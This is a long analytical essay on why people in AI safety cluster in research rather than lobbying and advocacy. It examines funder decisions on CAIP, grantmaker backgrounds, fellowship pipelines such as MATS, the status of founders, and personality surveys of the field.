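The timing of the staff departures doesn't perfectly match the funders' rejections either. Much of the original team quit soon after the first professional hires in winter 2023, and a co-founder left in spring 2024, yet CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Donors who decided after half an hour may not have known about the departures. By 2025, funders also had a longer record to judge and, as Open Philanthropy pointed out, more good advocacy groups to choose from.

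Hasty hiring may also be partly due to the nature of lobbying. Two researchers can start a research group and publish something. But congressional offices asked CAIP which voters it represented and what other groups thought of its bill, and CAIP found that it lost credibility if nobody on the staff could answer. Williams thinks a lobbying group needs a wider range of skills from the start, and so a larger budget. If so, funders who marked CAIP down for growing fast were partly penalizing it for being a lobbying group.

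One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal argued that if funders have all turned down a prominent group, outsiders should suspect a good reason, because funders know more than the public about a group's reputation and have little incentive to publish criticism. Green-Lowe replied that if any funder had said CAIP was offending people or getting in the way of better groups, that would probably have settled the matter.

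The many refusals may reflect the opinions of only a few people, which weakens the reader's argument. Some funders told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't a good use of money, and one SFF adviser also relied on contacts in Washington.

### Should advocates face a higher bar?

One of the two reasons Williams heard for the high standard is that advocacy groups compete for officials' limited time, so a mediocre group crowds out a better one. Williams doubts this, because legislators who attend one event on AI safety may become more willing to attend the next.

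The other reason is the risk of harm, which Williams takes more seriously. A failed research project mostly wastes effort, but a failed campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue or leave the country with a bad law. Such a law would be hard to remove, since Congress has fully repealed fewer than one law per two-year term on average. First impressions are also hard to undo, so the first person to raise AI safety with a congressional office has a particular responsibility.

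An example with invented numbers shows why this could justify a higher bar for lobbying. Suppose a strong research or lobbying team has a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good, or 2 units on average. A weak research team has a 2% chance, or 0.2 units on average. A weak lobbying team has the same 2% chance of doing good but also a 20% chance of doing 10 units of harm, so on average it does 1.8 units of net harm. If a funder can't tell strong teams from weak ones and meets equal numbers of both, the average research grant does 1.1 units of good and the average lobbying grant only 0.1.

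The funder should therefore demand better evidence of quality from lobbyists. But by the same calculation, a funder who could recognize a good lobbying team would gain 2 units from each grant instead of 0.1. So the risk of harm is a reason both to refuse applicants and to hire grantmakers who know politics.

Williams answers the worry about harm by arguing that AI was becoming political whatever AI safety groups did. AI companies would lobby and politicians would take sides, so funders should compare advocacy with what would happen without it. CAIP tried to limit the danger by working with offices in both parties. Its critics could also have asked for expiry dates in its model law. Williams accepts that funders should be stricter with advocates than with researchers, but doubts they should be as strict as they are.

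This is a good answer to anyone who hopes silence will keep AI out of politics, but it is less convincing against the fear that a clumsy advocate will make an existing fight worse. That fear seems closer to what Open Philanthropy meant when it questioned CAIP's political skill.

A very high bar for funding also has risks. Leicht warns that new donors may give the few established groups more money than they can use well, and that the groups may then overreach and provoke a backlash. Funders also get less blame for being too cautious than for paying for a campaign that splits the parties, because the split is visible and nobody can identify the law that an unfunded group would have gotten passed.

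### Who the grantmakers are

Green-Lowe suspects that funders undervalue advocacy because few of their staff have done any. For *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe reviewed the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, and counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and 5 with advocacy experience.

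To count fully as an advocate, someone needed several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job persuading people to adopt a political position. Only one person clearly qualified. Green-Lowe counted five doubtful cases at 50% each and ten people with roughly a year's worth of internships or side projects at 15% each, for a total of 5 advocates (1 + 2.5 + 1.5). Fifteen people had mainly research backgrounds. Adding half for each of the five doubtful cases and for three of the ten people with a little political experience brings the number of researchers to 19 (15 + 2.5 + 1.5).

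The ratio changes a great deal if the partial scores change.

| Choice | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 19 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Without any partial scores | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Without the people who had only minor political experience | 17.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| As above, but counting the doubtful cases wholly as advocates | 15 | 6 | 2.5 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every row. However, Green-Lowe set a lower standard for researchers than for advocates, counting recent graduates as researchers because university had shaped most of their experience. A graduate with no publications could count as a full researcher, while someone who had spent a year in politics counted as 15% of an advocate. The survey also included jobs that Longview hadn't yet filled and left out SFF's anonymous advisers.

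Green-Lowe sent the five funders a draft a week before publication. Several corrected errors, but none gave an explanation that satisfied Green-Lowe. Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision on CAIP. Funders also consult outsiders who know politics. Green-Lowe thinks these outsiders are often junior, such as first-time congressional fellows, and that grantmakers are more comfortable ignoring a consultant than ignoring a manager.

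Green-Lowe compares the survey's ratio with that of US AI governance as a whole, which has roughly three or four researchers per advocate, and concludes that grantmakers probably favor people like themselves. The similar ratios are weak evidence for this, because they depend on the partial scores and could arise without any bias. Funders recruit from the same small field as the organizations they support, so if most early members of the field were researchers, both groups would be mostly researchers even if every grant were fair. A funder with good reasons to prefer research would also hire people who could judge it.

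Open Philanthropy did support another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Green-Lowe describes as concentrating on more moderate bills than CAIP's. The funders may have been more wary of CAIP's ambitious demands than of lobbying itself. That would resemble the preference for moderate groups that Jenkins and Eckert found among civil rights funders.

A better test of bias would compare how grantmakers with different backgrounds judge the same proposals. Suppose former researchers and former lobbyists read 20 research proposals and 20 lobbying proposals with the applicants' names removed, and each group approves ten of the research proposals. If the former researchers approved three of the lobbying proposals and the former lobbyists approved eight, background would be affecting the decisions. That result wouldn't show which group was right, since former lobbyists may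 overrate lobbying. If both groups approved three, that would be evidence against Green-Lowe's explanation.

Some of the data for such a comparison may already exist. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and others could add their scores. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of those scores by the managers' backgrounds. If the fund's parent organization kept the records, checking them would take far less work than running a new experiment.

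## Training programs, hiring and status

Someone who wants a job in AI safety usually starts with an introductory course, often one from BlueDot Impact. The next steps on the best-known route are ARENA, a technical bootcamp, and SPAR, where people work part-time and remotely on a research project with a mentor. The step after that is MATS, which pays fellows to do research full-time for about three months under experienced researchers, some of them from AI companies. Fellows who do well go on to junior research jobs. Many people who would rather lobby or run an organization follow this route first because those careers have no comparable one.

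After the introductory course, nearly every step tests research skill. MATS advises prospective applicants to do their own research projects, practice coding and publish their findings. A newcomer may therefore do months of research before applying for research training.

The most detailed account of how MATS chooses people is a set of unsigned working analyses from May 2026. They aren't on MATS's website and their origin is unconfirmed, so the figures need some caution. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. According to *Are the composite weights right?*, applicants for experimental research got a combined score weighted 50% on research skill, 35% on technical skill and 15% on soft skills.

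Policy applicants faced a different test, but research skill still mattered most. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* compares applicants whom mentors shortlisted with those they didn't. If one applicant were picked at random from each group, the shortlisted one would have the higher research score about 79% of the time and the higher soft-skills score about 61% of the time. Mentors shortlisted none of the 91 policy applicants with low research scores, but would have shortlisted about seven of them if they had ignored research skill.

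It makes sense for research programs to choose good researchers, but this is a problem if the programs also supply the field's lobbyists, managers and founders, as Chris Clay says they do.

### Counting the places

Clay finished a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, then spent six months applying to others without success. In 2025, after about 30 hours of research and conversations with people in the field, Clay counted more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships, of which only three were for non-researchers. The research fellowships accepted fewer than 5% of applicants, and each of the other three accepted 2% or fewer.

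By April 2026 the gap had narrowed a little. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organizations about to launch a program for non-researchers, counted about seven fellowships for this group, with around 300 places that year. They expected about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people, which would leave non-researchers with 11% to 13% of all places.

Clay argues that researchers aren't what the field most lacks, which would weaken the case for a pipeline like this, and cites a survey of 25 leaders who rated leadership, policy expertise and media skills as the most valuable to recruit for. This is almost certainly Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, which had 25 respondents and the same skills near the top. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave leadership and strategy an average of 6.8 and philosophical training 3.0, and many technical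 skills were in the lower part of the list.

The Rethink Priorities survey is weak evidence about AI safety. It asked which skills the effective altruism movement needed, and that movement also works on global health and farm animals. On average, respondents thought only 27% of the movement's resources should go to AI. They were attending a forum whose organizers had chosen them partly with branding and fundraising in mind, so a high score for media skills is not surprising. They also had only 30 minutes for a long survey, and several said their answers might change if they thought for longer.

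In February 2026, 58 AI safety leaders at a summit on existential risk each chose up to three areas of the field that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the top choices, while only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their similar views and given them influential essays to read beforehand. Even so, few of these leaders thought research was among the areas most in need of resources, although the field mostly trains researchers.

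### What a research filter does to advocates

Clay thinks the pipeline works in three ways, beginning with a filter. To win a research fellowship, an applicant must be very good at research and keen to do it for a living. People who get in are more likely to stay in AI safety, so employers later hire from this group for other jobs too. Clay suspects many of the field's lobbyists and managers are therefore using their second-best skills.

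How much this matters depends on whether good researchers also tend to be good advocates. Suppose both abilities follow a bell curve among applicants, and a program admits exactly the top 5% on research. Those admitted would average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on research. If the correlation between the two abilities is 0.3, they would average 0.3 × 2.06, or 0.62 standard deviations above the mean, on advocacy. That is better than about 73% of applicants, which is good but not exceptional.

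| Correlation between research and advocacy ability | Average advocacy ability of those admitted, in standard deviations above the mean | Percentile among applicants | Share of the best 5% of advocates who get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50th | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 73rd | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 85th | 24% |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 93rd | 39% |
| 1 | 2.06 | 98th | 100% |

The last column matters most to a small lobbying group, which needs a few excellent people more than a good average. The program turns away 86% of the applicants who would make the best advocates when the correlation is 0.3, and still turns away most of them when it is 0.7.

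Clay suggests that someone who just misses a fellowship, at the 94th percentile for research, could well be at the 99th for advocacy or government work. If the correlation between research and advocacy ability were 0.3, about one in 40 people with that research score would reach the 99th percentile for advocacy, compared with one in 100 of all applicants. A program would still need some way to find these few people.

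Real programs also measure research ability imperfectly. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared MATS fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS had already rejected the weakest applicants, so its screening probably works better on the whole pool than among the fellows it admitted. But if application scores correlate at 0.5 with real research ability, the people admitted average only 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on research and 0.31 on advocacy, assuming that errors in the scores are unrelated to advocacy. The field would then be turning away good advocates for a rather uncertain gain in research talent.

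Nobody seems to have measured the correlation among applicants. It could be fairly high, since both jobs reward intelligence and hard work, or close to zero, if the patience that suits a researcher tends to come with a dislike of meetings. Personality surveys have some bearing on that second possibility. The illustration also leaves out natural campaigners who consider a research fellowship but never apply.

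### Permission to do research

Clay's second mechanism is what newcomers infer from the programs they see. Research fellowships receive thousands of applications a year, while few people write to organizations unprompted to offer other kinds of help. A fellowship gives people a recognized goal and, in Clay's phrase, "permission" to pursue it. Many then try to become researchers when something else would suit them better.

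The number of programs alone gives applicants some reason to see research as more promising. Suppose an applicant had an independent 5% chance at each of 20 research programs. The chance of getting into at least one would be 64%, compared with 6% for someone applying to three other programs with a 2% chance at each. In practice, the programs look for similar things, so a person rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by the next, and hardly anyone applies to 20.

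Programs seem to influence careers. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, reports a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one program or organization that Open Philanthropy's field-building team was funding. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The funder was in effect asking about its own work and had found some respondents through the programs themselves, so the true share may well be lower. The result still counts against the idea that temperament alone decides what work people do.

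Bergal also collected career stories, which show how people enter AI safety without working their way up through research. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research wasn't interesting, and worked as a web developer. Weinberg had earlier helped an acquaintance from a workshop run a conference that the acquaintance had taken on at the last minute. That experience later inspired Weinberg to found The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI. Aric Floyd, a former film and television actor, did several short community-building jobs before a colleague from one of them brought him in to present videos for 80,000 Hours. Both did well, but they relied on personal connections, and a stranger with the same talents would have had trouble finding anywhere to apply.

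### Proving commitment

The third mechanism is that former research fellows can more easily prove that they care about the cause. Clay imagines two applicants for a senior job managing people. One did MATS, became a researcher and rose to manage other researchers. The other got an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. The second may give a tenth of their income to charity and run a local AI safety group, but Clay thinks many employers would still regard the first as more committed because of the fellowship, even though a researcher would have wanted it anyway.

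The selection data provide a little evidence for this. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organization correlated more strongly with admission to the program than any other type of reference. This may be because insiders are good judges of applicants. But the pattern also favors people who already have contacts, and a congressional aide is unlikely to have a referee at an AI safety laboratory.

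Outsiders from government may face a more direct prejudice. One commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* had heard from several people that candidates with government experience were "too rigid and rule-bound" for the field. This is only one person's report, but the complaint is odd because people in the field want governments to write rules.

Completing a fellowship may be weak evidence of commitment. One prominent critic of MATS claimed that about half of its recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. Someone who had been a fellow in two cohorts saw some truth in this, but said most fellows were very concerned about the danger. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that the fellows' technical ability had steadily improved, which does not answer the criticism.

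The best answer to Clay came from a reader with long experience of hiring, who would choose the former researcher for the management job. The reader argued that a technical person can learn to manage adequately, while a manager with an MBA can't easily learn enough about the research to set priorities. Commitment had little to do with the choice, and the reader had hired several people who seemed less devoted to the cause than either of Clay's applicants. Clay replied, "You've changed my mind". A former civil servant also agreed with the reader, having taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organization, all of whom dropped out.

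Clay may have conceded too much. The argument is sound for people who will manage researchers, but lobbyists don't have to decide which experiment to run next. 80,000 Hours says that a background in technical or policy research can help an advocate but usually isn't required, and some advocates told it that candidates occasionally overestimate how much expertise they need. Clay's reader also admitted that familiarity with a program matters. Two or three of the four unconventional people the reader had hired might have missed out if the person reading their applications hadn't understood what made them stand out. People from politics will have the same problem whenever a researcher reads their CV.

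### Do founders rank below researchers?

Kidd's complaint about status is related to Clay's. He thinks that founders and field-builders have less status than researchers and prolific writers, and that talented organizers notice this and go elsewhere. He has a stake in this, and admits that much of his case is opinion with less support than he would like.

Kidd says that the founders of AI safety organizations interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast nearly always do a lot of research too. He says groups that train or house other people get little attention, and he thought 80,000 Hours' advice on founding organizations looked unfinished. He also says that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement because it would lower the quality of the field.

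His other evidence comes from MATS. Mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, but the number of researchers the program placed in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. Kidd wants AI safety to grow at least tenfold in eight years, but at 1.25-fold a year the field would grow about sixfold.

These growth figures show that demand for training has outrun supply, which could happen even if everyone admired founders. Rapid growth in applications may also reflect public interest in AI more than the number of good candidates. The podcast evidence is more relevant, but it could mean either that the interviewers undervalue organizers or that the most successful founders needed to understand the research. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, used a MATS fellowship to work out the research agenda for Apollo Research and to find its first staff. Kidd joined the leadership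 of MATS by going through the program as a researcher and sending an organizer a document on how to improve it.

Several readers doubted that founders have low status. One thought that starting an organization earned plenty of respect, at least once it had some momentum. Another pointed out that the most obvious founders in AI safety are the people who started OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader who disagreed with Clay about hiring ranked leadership and strategy highest in the field, with government and policy expertise not far behind. If that is right, Abbott's theory that colleagues most admire the purest work fits AI safety badly. Managers and communicators probably do get less esteem than their importance deserves, as the same reader accepted.

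Some people also have good reasons to discourage weak founders. Unlike a junior researcher, a founder has no supervisor to ask about difficult strategic choices, and may get no clear sign when those choices are wrong. One experienced reader thought that most attempts to found new organizations in their own branch of research would fail, and that urging junior people to try wasn't the way to get better founders.

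Field-building can go wrong more directly, because recruiters can't control what their recruits do next. The argument for it is that spending a year persuading an equally talented friend to join the field adds a whole career's work. One reader helped with recruitment workshops for the research institute MIRI between 2018 and 2020. The reader's clearest effect was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, the participant went to OpenAI to make its models more capable.

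Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's field-building team, still thinks the field badly underrates this work. She believes many of the people large research and policy organizations are now hiring could start or help build field-building groups, and would do more good there. Her team had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmakers, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She wrote partly because she and her colleagues seemed keener on this work than the people they hoped would do it. So for field-building, at least, workers seem more reluctant than the largest funder. The same may not be true of lobbying, since most of the projects she wants are events, courses and written or video content.

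### Is research the safe career?

Pursuing a research career is risky for newcomers because AI safety fellowships together receive more applications each year than the field has workers, according to Clay. People in the field sometimes call the rejected applicants "bycatch", after the unwanted fish in a trawler's net. The idea that timid people choose research assumes that research is a safe career, which may be true only for people who already have research jobs.

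Getting a fellowship greatly improves a person's odds of finding a job in AI safety. MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, though some would have found such work anyway, because MATS had selected the most promising applicants. In 2026, however, research fellowships expected to train about twice as many people as the roughly 1,100 full-time workers Stephen McAleese counted in the entire field in 2025. Many of their graduates will find jobs in the field only if it keeps growing fast.

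Employers' accounts suggest that qualified applicants now face more competition for research jobs than for non-research ones. Kairos and Constellation, drawing on their own experience and anecdotes from other organizations, say that a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a program manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the basic requirements. This fits with the very low acceptance rates at non-research fellowships. Many people want non-research jobs, but few have had a chance to show that they can do them, and organizations are reluctant to try out beginners where mistakes have serious consequences.

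Researchers are paid more, though how much more is uncertain. Trainees' pay is the easiest to compare. Constellation's Astra Fellowship, which is mainly for research, pays $8,400 a month for five months. MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, plus housing and meals. The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation set up for non-researchers, pays $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. Once housing is included, the gap between these programs may be small.

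Salaries in permanent jobs are harder to compare. CAIP's budget came to about $160,000 per employee, including health insurance, so the average salary was lower than that. Technical researchers can usually expect more because AI companies compete for them. Companies don't compete this way for governance researchers at think tanks, who may earn about as much as advocates who depend on the same donors. If so, pay is a strong reason for engineers to avoid lobbying but only a slight one for policy analysts.

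Advocates and researchers both have insecure careers, but advocates depend on fewer employers. All ten people at CAIP lost their jobs when its donors stopped giving. Researchers also rely on grants, and independent researchers lost a source of money when the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. But a technical researcher who loses a grant can still apply to an AI company. One person at the February summit complained that most fellowships already served as internships for those companies.

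80,000 Hours says that people can carry campaign experience from one cause to another, for example from animal welfare or consumer protection to AI. It recommends that people without such experience spend a year in a legislator's office, public relations or lobbying before looking for a job in AI advocacy. It also warns that anyone who hopes to work in government should expect employers to examine their social media. This is less of a concern for a researcher who has published only a few uncontroversial papers.

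AI may change these comparisons. One reader of Bergal's article guessed that half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never be as good at research as AI systems. Another replied that very little of what people achieve in AI safety comes from their research anyway. If the first reader is roughly right, students who choose research for its security have misjudged how secure it is. But students choose careers based on what they believe about them, and the many paid, well-known fellowships make research look secure even if it isn't.

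### New ways in

Career advisers and training programs have begun to respond. A 2026 review of AI advocacy by 80,000 Hours describes specific jobs, from drafting bills to organizing volunteers, and lists seven organizations worth considering. It quotes an expert who tells newcomers, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." But 80,000 Hours recommends advocacy only to people who would be especially good at it, and says they should already have some relevant experience or be able to get it.

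The Generator Residency admitted its first residents in summer 2026. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* lists their projects, which include a shared directory of job candidates, a course for new managers, support for university groups and several jobs as assistants to senior leaders. Nearly all of this is field-building. Some projects may produce advocates later. These include a weekend for 40 champion debaters and a workshop for mid-career professionals with experience in government, law or communications. Another project offers 15 people about a week in Washington to explore policy careers, but it recruits only people who already work on technical AI safety.

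MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* describes a new ten-week track, first offered in autumn 2026, in which fellows start a project with advice from founders and chief executives. MATS says that AI safety now has more promising ideas than managers to carry them out. Kidd had argued much the same a year earlier, and MATS, his program, has now acted on it. Like the Generator Residency, though, the track mostly prepares people to build organizations, and someone who wanted to learn to lobby would do better in a congressional office.

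Money for changing careers is easier to find than it was. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to move full-time into work on AI safety or biosecurity, and has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. Coefficient Giving has a similar program, and the two organizations assessed its applications together for several weeks from May 2026. Either a lobbyist or a researcher could live on such a grant while looking for a first job in AI safety.

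BlueDot also makes grants closer to advocacy. BlueDot's *Grants* lists $803,000 in 11 grants to journalists, writers and video-makers, and $1.5 million in 19 grants to people starting projects or organizations. The media grants total less than a sixth of the money for career transitions, even though BlueDot's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* calls for more of the work they support. The difference doesn't prove that BlueDot prefers to fund career transitions, because the media program may be newer or have had fewer good applicants.

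In December 2025, Luke Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* said that Coefficient Giving and other funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done, including policy advice and advocacy in many neglected countries. Training would help to supply such applicants, but BlueDot's transition grants require evidence of recent achievement, preferably work on AI safety or biosecurity. A researcher can offer a paper from SPAR or MATS, while a campaigner from another cause can offer a past campaign, which BlueDot says it will consider but which its reviewers may not know how to judge.

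## Personality surveys of the field

According to the temperament explanation, most people in AI safety would choose research even if advocacy were equally well rewarded, because they enjoy solitary intellectual work and dislike persuasion or conflict. Jason Green-Lowe argues that temperament affects ability as well as taste, because the best advocates are "typically extroverts who enjoy making and maintaining connections with lots of ...", and few people who choose a life of quiet reading and writing are like that.

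Psychologists usually describe personality with five traits, the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and imagination, and conscientiousness covers being organized and reliable. Extraversion covers sociability and assertiveness, agreeableness covers warmth and cooperation, and neuroticism is a tendency to worry and get upset. If the temperament explanation is right, people in AI safety should score low on extraversion. They should also score high on agreeableness or neuroticism, since agreeable people dislike quarrels and anxious people suffer more from a hostile reception.

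### AE Studio's survey

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. It also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism who didn't do technical alignment work. It recruited nearly all respondents through posts on two web forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. According to the recruitment post, AE Studio's *survey for alignment researchers*, the survey took 10 to 15 minutes. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

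Respondents rated themselves on the Big Five personality traits and answered standard questions about risk-taking, self-control, patience and moral values. Both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The gap was largest for neuroticism and smallest for extraversion. Alignment researchers scored slightly lower than the general population on agreeableness, but the difference could be due to chance.

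High extraversion is the opposite of what the temperament explanation predicts. One reader from the field was surprised by the finding, then decided it made sense. The reader is strongly introverted, but "probably could not have done AI Safety" without constantly socializing and contacting people. If newcomers find jobs through conferences and acquaintances, shy people may give up on the field before anyone surveys them.

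The "general population" that AE Studio compared with alignment researchers was a sample of 3,565 Brazilian adults. Their scores came from *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions* (Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues, 2023), which tested a personality questionnaire. Mastrascusa and colleagues recruited them through social media and university emails in late 2020, during the pandemic, when many people may have felt less sociable than usual. More than 70% of the Brazilians were women, while AE Studio's alignment researchers were 84% male and mostly under 30. The scoring is also unclear. The Brazilians answered on a scale from 1 to 5, but the paper gives typical scores on a range from 0 to 5, and AE Studio notes only that its own scores start at zero.

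The difference in sex can't explain the high neuroticism, because women usually score higher on that trait than men. The extraversion gap deserves little weight, though, because it was the smallest of the four and a mismatch between the samples could easily have produced it.

Comparisons between AE Studio's two groups are safer, because both answered the same questions at the same time. The effective altruists were more agreeable and more conscientious than the alignment researchers. AE Studio's test statistics imply gaps of about 0.34 and 0.30 standard deviations, which are fairly small. If alignment researchers are a little less agreeable than people who work on global health or animal welfare, an unusual dislike of conflict probably doesn't explain why they stay in research. However, people who are comfortable arguing with strangers on a forum may not be comfortable facing a hostile senator.

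Fewer than 15% of either group had a strong taste for risk. AE Studio suspects that caution and sensitivity to bad outcomes attract people to the cause and may also stop them from doing bold work. But it doesn't report how many people in general have a strong taste for risk, so these groups may be typical. It also found that some leaders of alignment organizations were extremely optimistic by temperament. Only 18% of the alignment sample, about 22 people, were helping to lead an organization, and running a successful one might make anyone more optimistic.

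The survey may not represent alignment researchers well. One respondent took part because AI Safety Camp, a research program then short of money, had shared the survey with its members, and the $40 donation for completing it could go to the camp. The camp received 37 of the roughly 93 donations, although only seven respondents said they were involved with it. A reader who had abandoned the survey partway through suspected that busy senior people had done the same. AE Studio replied that $40 for 15 minutes was generous, that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding, and that about 75% had worked on alignment for more than a year.

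A bigger problem for the temperament explanation is that AE Studio didn't study advocates or governance researchers, the subject of Green-Lowe's complaint, as separate groups. Any who took part were included among the 250 effective altruists, along with people working on malaria and chicken welfare.

### The EA Survey

Rethink Priorities had older data than AE Studio but a better comparison group. About 1,500 people answered ten Big Five questions, two for each trait, in the 2018 EA Survey, a large survey of effective altruists. Rethink Priorities compared them with other people of the same age and sex. It published the results in 2024, partly because AE Studio had just published its own.

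Men in the EA Survey were less neurotic than other men, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations among those aged 21 to 40. Younger men and older women were more conscientious than their peers. Respondents averaged 3.7 for extraversion and 4.5 for agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 7. Rethink Priorities concluded that its respondents were less extraverted, agreeable and neurotic than AE Studio's.

The surveys' results differ partly because their questions did. Respondents to the EA Survey tended to call themselves "sympathetic, warm", but many also agreed that they were "critical, quarrelsome", which lowered their agreeableness scores. AE Studio's questionnaire had no item like "critical, quarrelsome", so someone who is kind to strangers and blunt in an argument would look more agreeable in its survey.

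The samples also differed, since AE Studio sought effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause. To check whether this mattered, Rethink Priorities looked at the roughly 250 people in its own data who volunteered for more than five hours a week. Their extraversion fell between the results of the two surveys, so commitment may explain some of the gap in extraversion. But their agreeableness was close to that of other EA Survey respondents, and their neuroticism was lower still. The six years between the surveys probably matter less, because the movement's mix of ages and sexes had hardly changed.

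Nobody has a good explanation for the disagreement about neuroticism. It matters because a thick skin is one of the qualities that 80,000 Hours looks for in an advocate. If Rethink Priorities is right, male effective altruists should cope with public attack better than most men. Its result is the more believable of the two because it used age and sex norms, but most of its respondents didn't work on AI.

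The EA Survey supports the claim that effective altruists enjoy intellectual work. Respondents averaged 4.35 out of 5 on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people like thinking hard, well above samples from the United States and the United Kingdom. They reported less sympathy for people in trouble than American students did, but were about as likely to try to see things from another person's point of view, a habit that advocates need when they have to win over a skeptical legislator. Respondents who did this less often were more likely to favor causes such as AI risk, though the link was weak.

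People who enjoy hard thought don't necessarily dislike persuasion. A lobbyist who likes legal puzzles may be better at drafting a bill and may also enjoy defending it.

Later editions of the EA Survey dropped the personality questions to save space, and nobody seems to have published a newer personality survey of AI safety. Stephen McAleese's counts imply that the field nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Many people now in the field joined after AE Studio collected its data.

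### Private opinions

AE Studio also asked people which single quality makes someone most effective, and how they thought their community would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many others would choose high intelligence, and underestimated support for hard work, collaboration and people skills. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, say alignment researchers overestimated the value placed on intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. In its fuller account, AE Studio gives that figure for the effective altruists and says their error was larger than the alignment researchers', so the factor for alignment researchers is probably smaller.

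This result fits fear for reputation better than it fits temperament. Suppose 20% of a community think intelligence matters most, but its members believe that 50% do. A newcomer who wants the community's respect might write a clever paper instead of organizing a meeting with officials, even though most colleagues would have admired the meeting more than the newcomer expected. Effective altruists similarly overestimated how much others valued learning research and coding, and underestimated how much others valued learning communication and people skills. If such mistakes keep people in research, telling them what their colleagues think would be a simple remedy.

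More than 60% of the alignment researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development." Most also thought current research was not on track to solve alignment in time. It may seem odd that people with these views do research, and critics could take it as a sign that they stay in it for reasons other than their judgment.

AE Studio's survey can't show whether supporters of a pause leave research to campaign for one, because it invited only researchers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 AI safety researchers wanted a pause, and 400 of those supporters left to campaign for it. A survey of the remaining 600 researchers would find 400 supporters, or 67%. Critics might conclude that supporters had done nothing about their opinion, even though half of the original 800 had changed careers because of it.

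The question also combined two policies, slowing progress and pausing it completely. AE Studio said it only wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable, but someone who wants slower progress may think a complete pause impossible or harmful. Supporters of either policy may have good reasons to stay in research. They may believe that a pause is unlikely, that governments will need better tests before they can enforce one, or that they would make poor lobbyists. Some may sign open letters or talk to officials in their spare time, which the survey didn't measure.

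The result weakens one form of the rival explanation, that researchers avoid politics because they see no policy worth supporting, since most of these researchers favored a drastic one. But a reader who filtered the data reported that support was around 55% among people who had published a paper and around 75% among those who had not. Published researchers might be better informed, or more attached to the work that built their reputations. The difference could also arise if many of the camp's members were unpublished and wanted a pause.

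Alignment researchers were keenest on testing models and on studying their inner workings. AE Studio suspects this is because progress in these areas is easier to measure and brings more prestige. That would be an incentive effect, but AE Studio prefers neglected lines of research and so has a reason to think the popular ones are overrated.

### Interests and aptitude

Psychologists who study careers pay more attention to interests than to the Big Five personality traits. The American psychologist John Holland sorted interests and jobs into six types: realistic, investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional. Investigative people like to analyze problems, while enterprising people like to persuade and lead. Holland arranged the types in a hexagon, with similar types next to each other and investigative opposite enterprising. If Holland was right, a field made up largely of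 strongly investigative people should contain few who are inclined to lobby.

Interests predict careers fairly well. In "How Accurate Are Interest Inventories?" (2020), Alexander Hanna and James Rounds pooled earlier studies and found that interest questionnaires correctly predicted people's career choices about half the time, compared with a sixth of the time for guessing among six equally common types. But those studies cover careers as different as engineering and sales. A governance researcher and an AI lobbyist read many of the same papers and worry about the same dangers, so their interests probably differ less.

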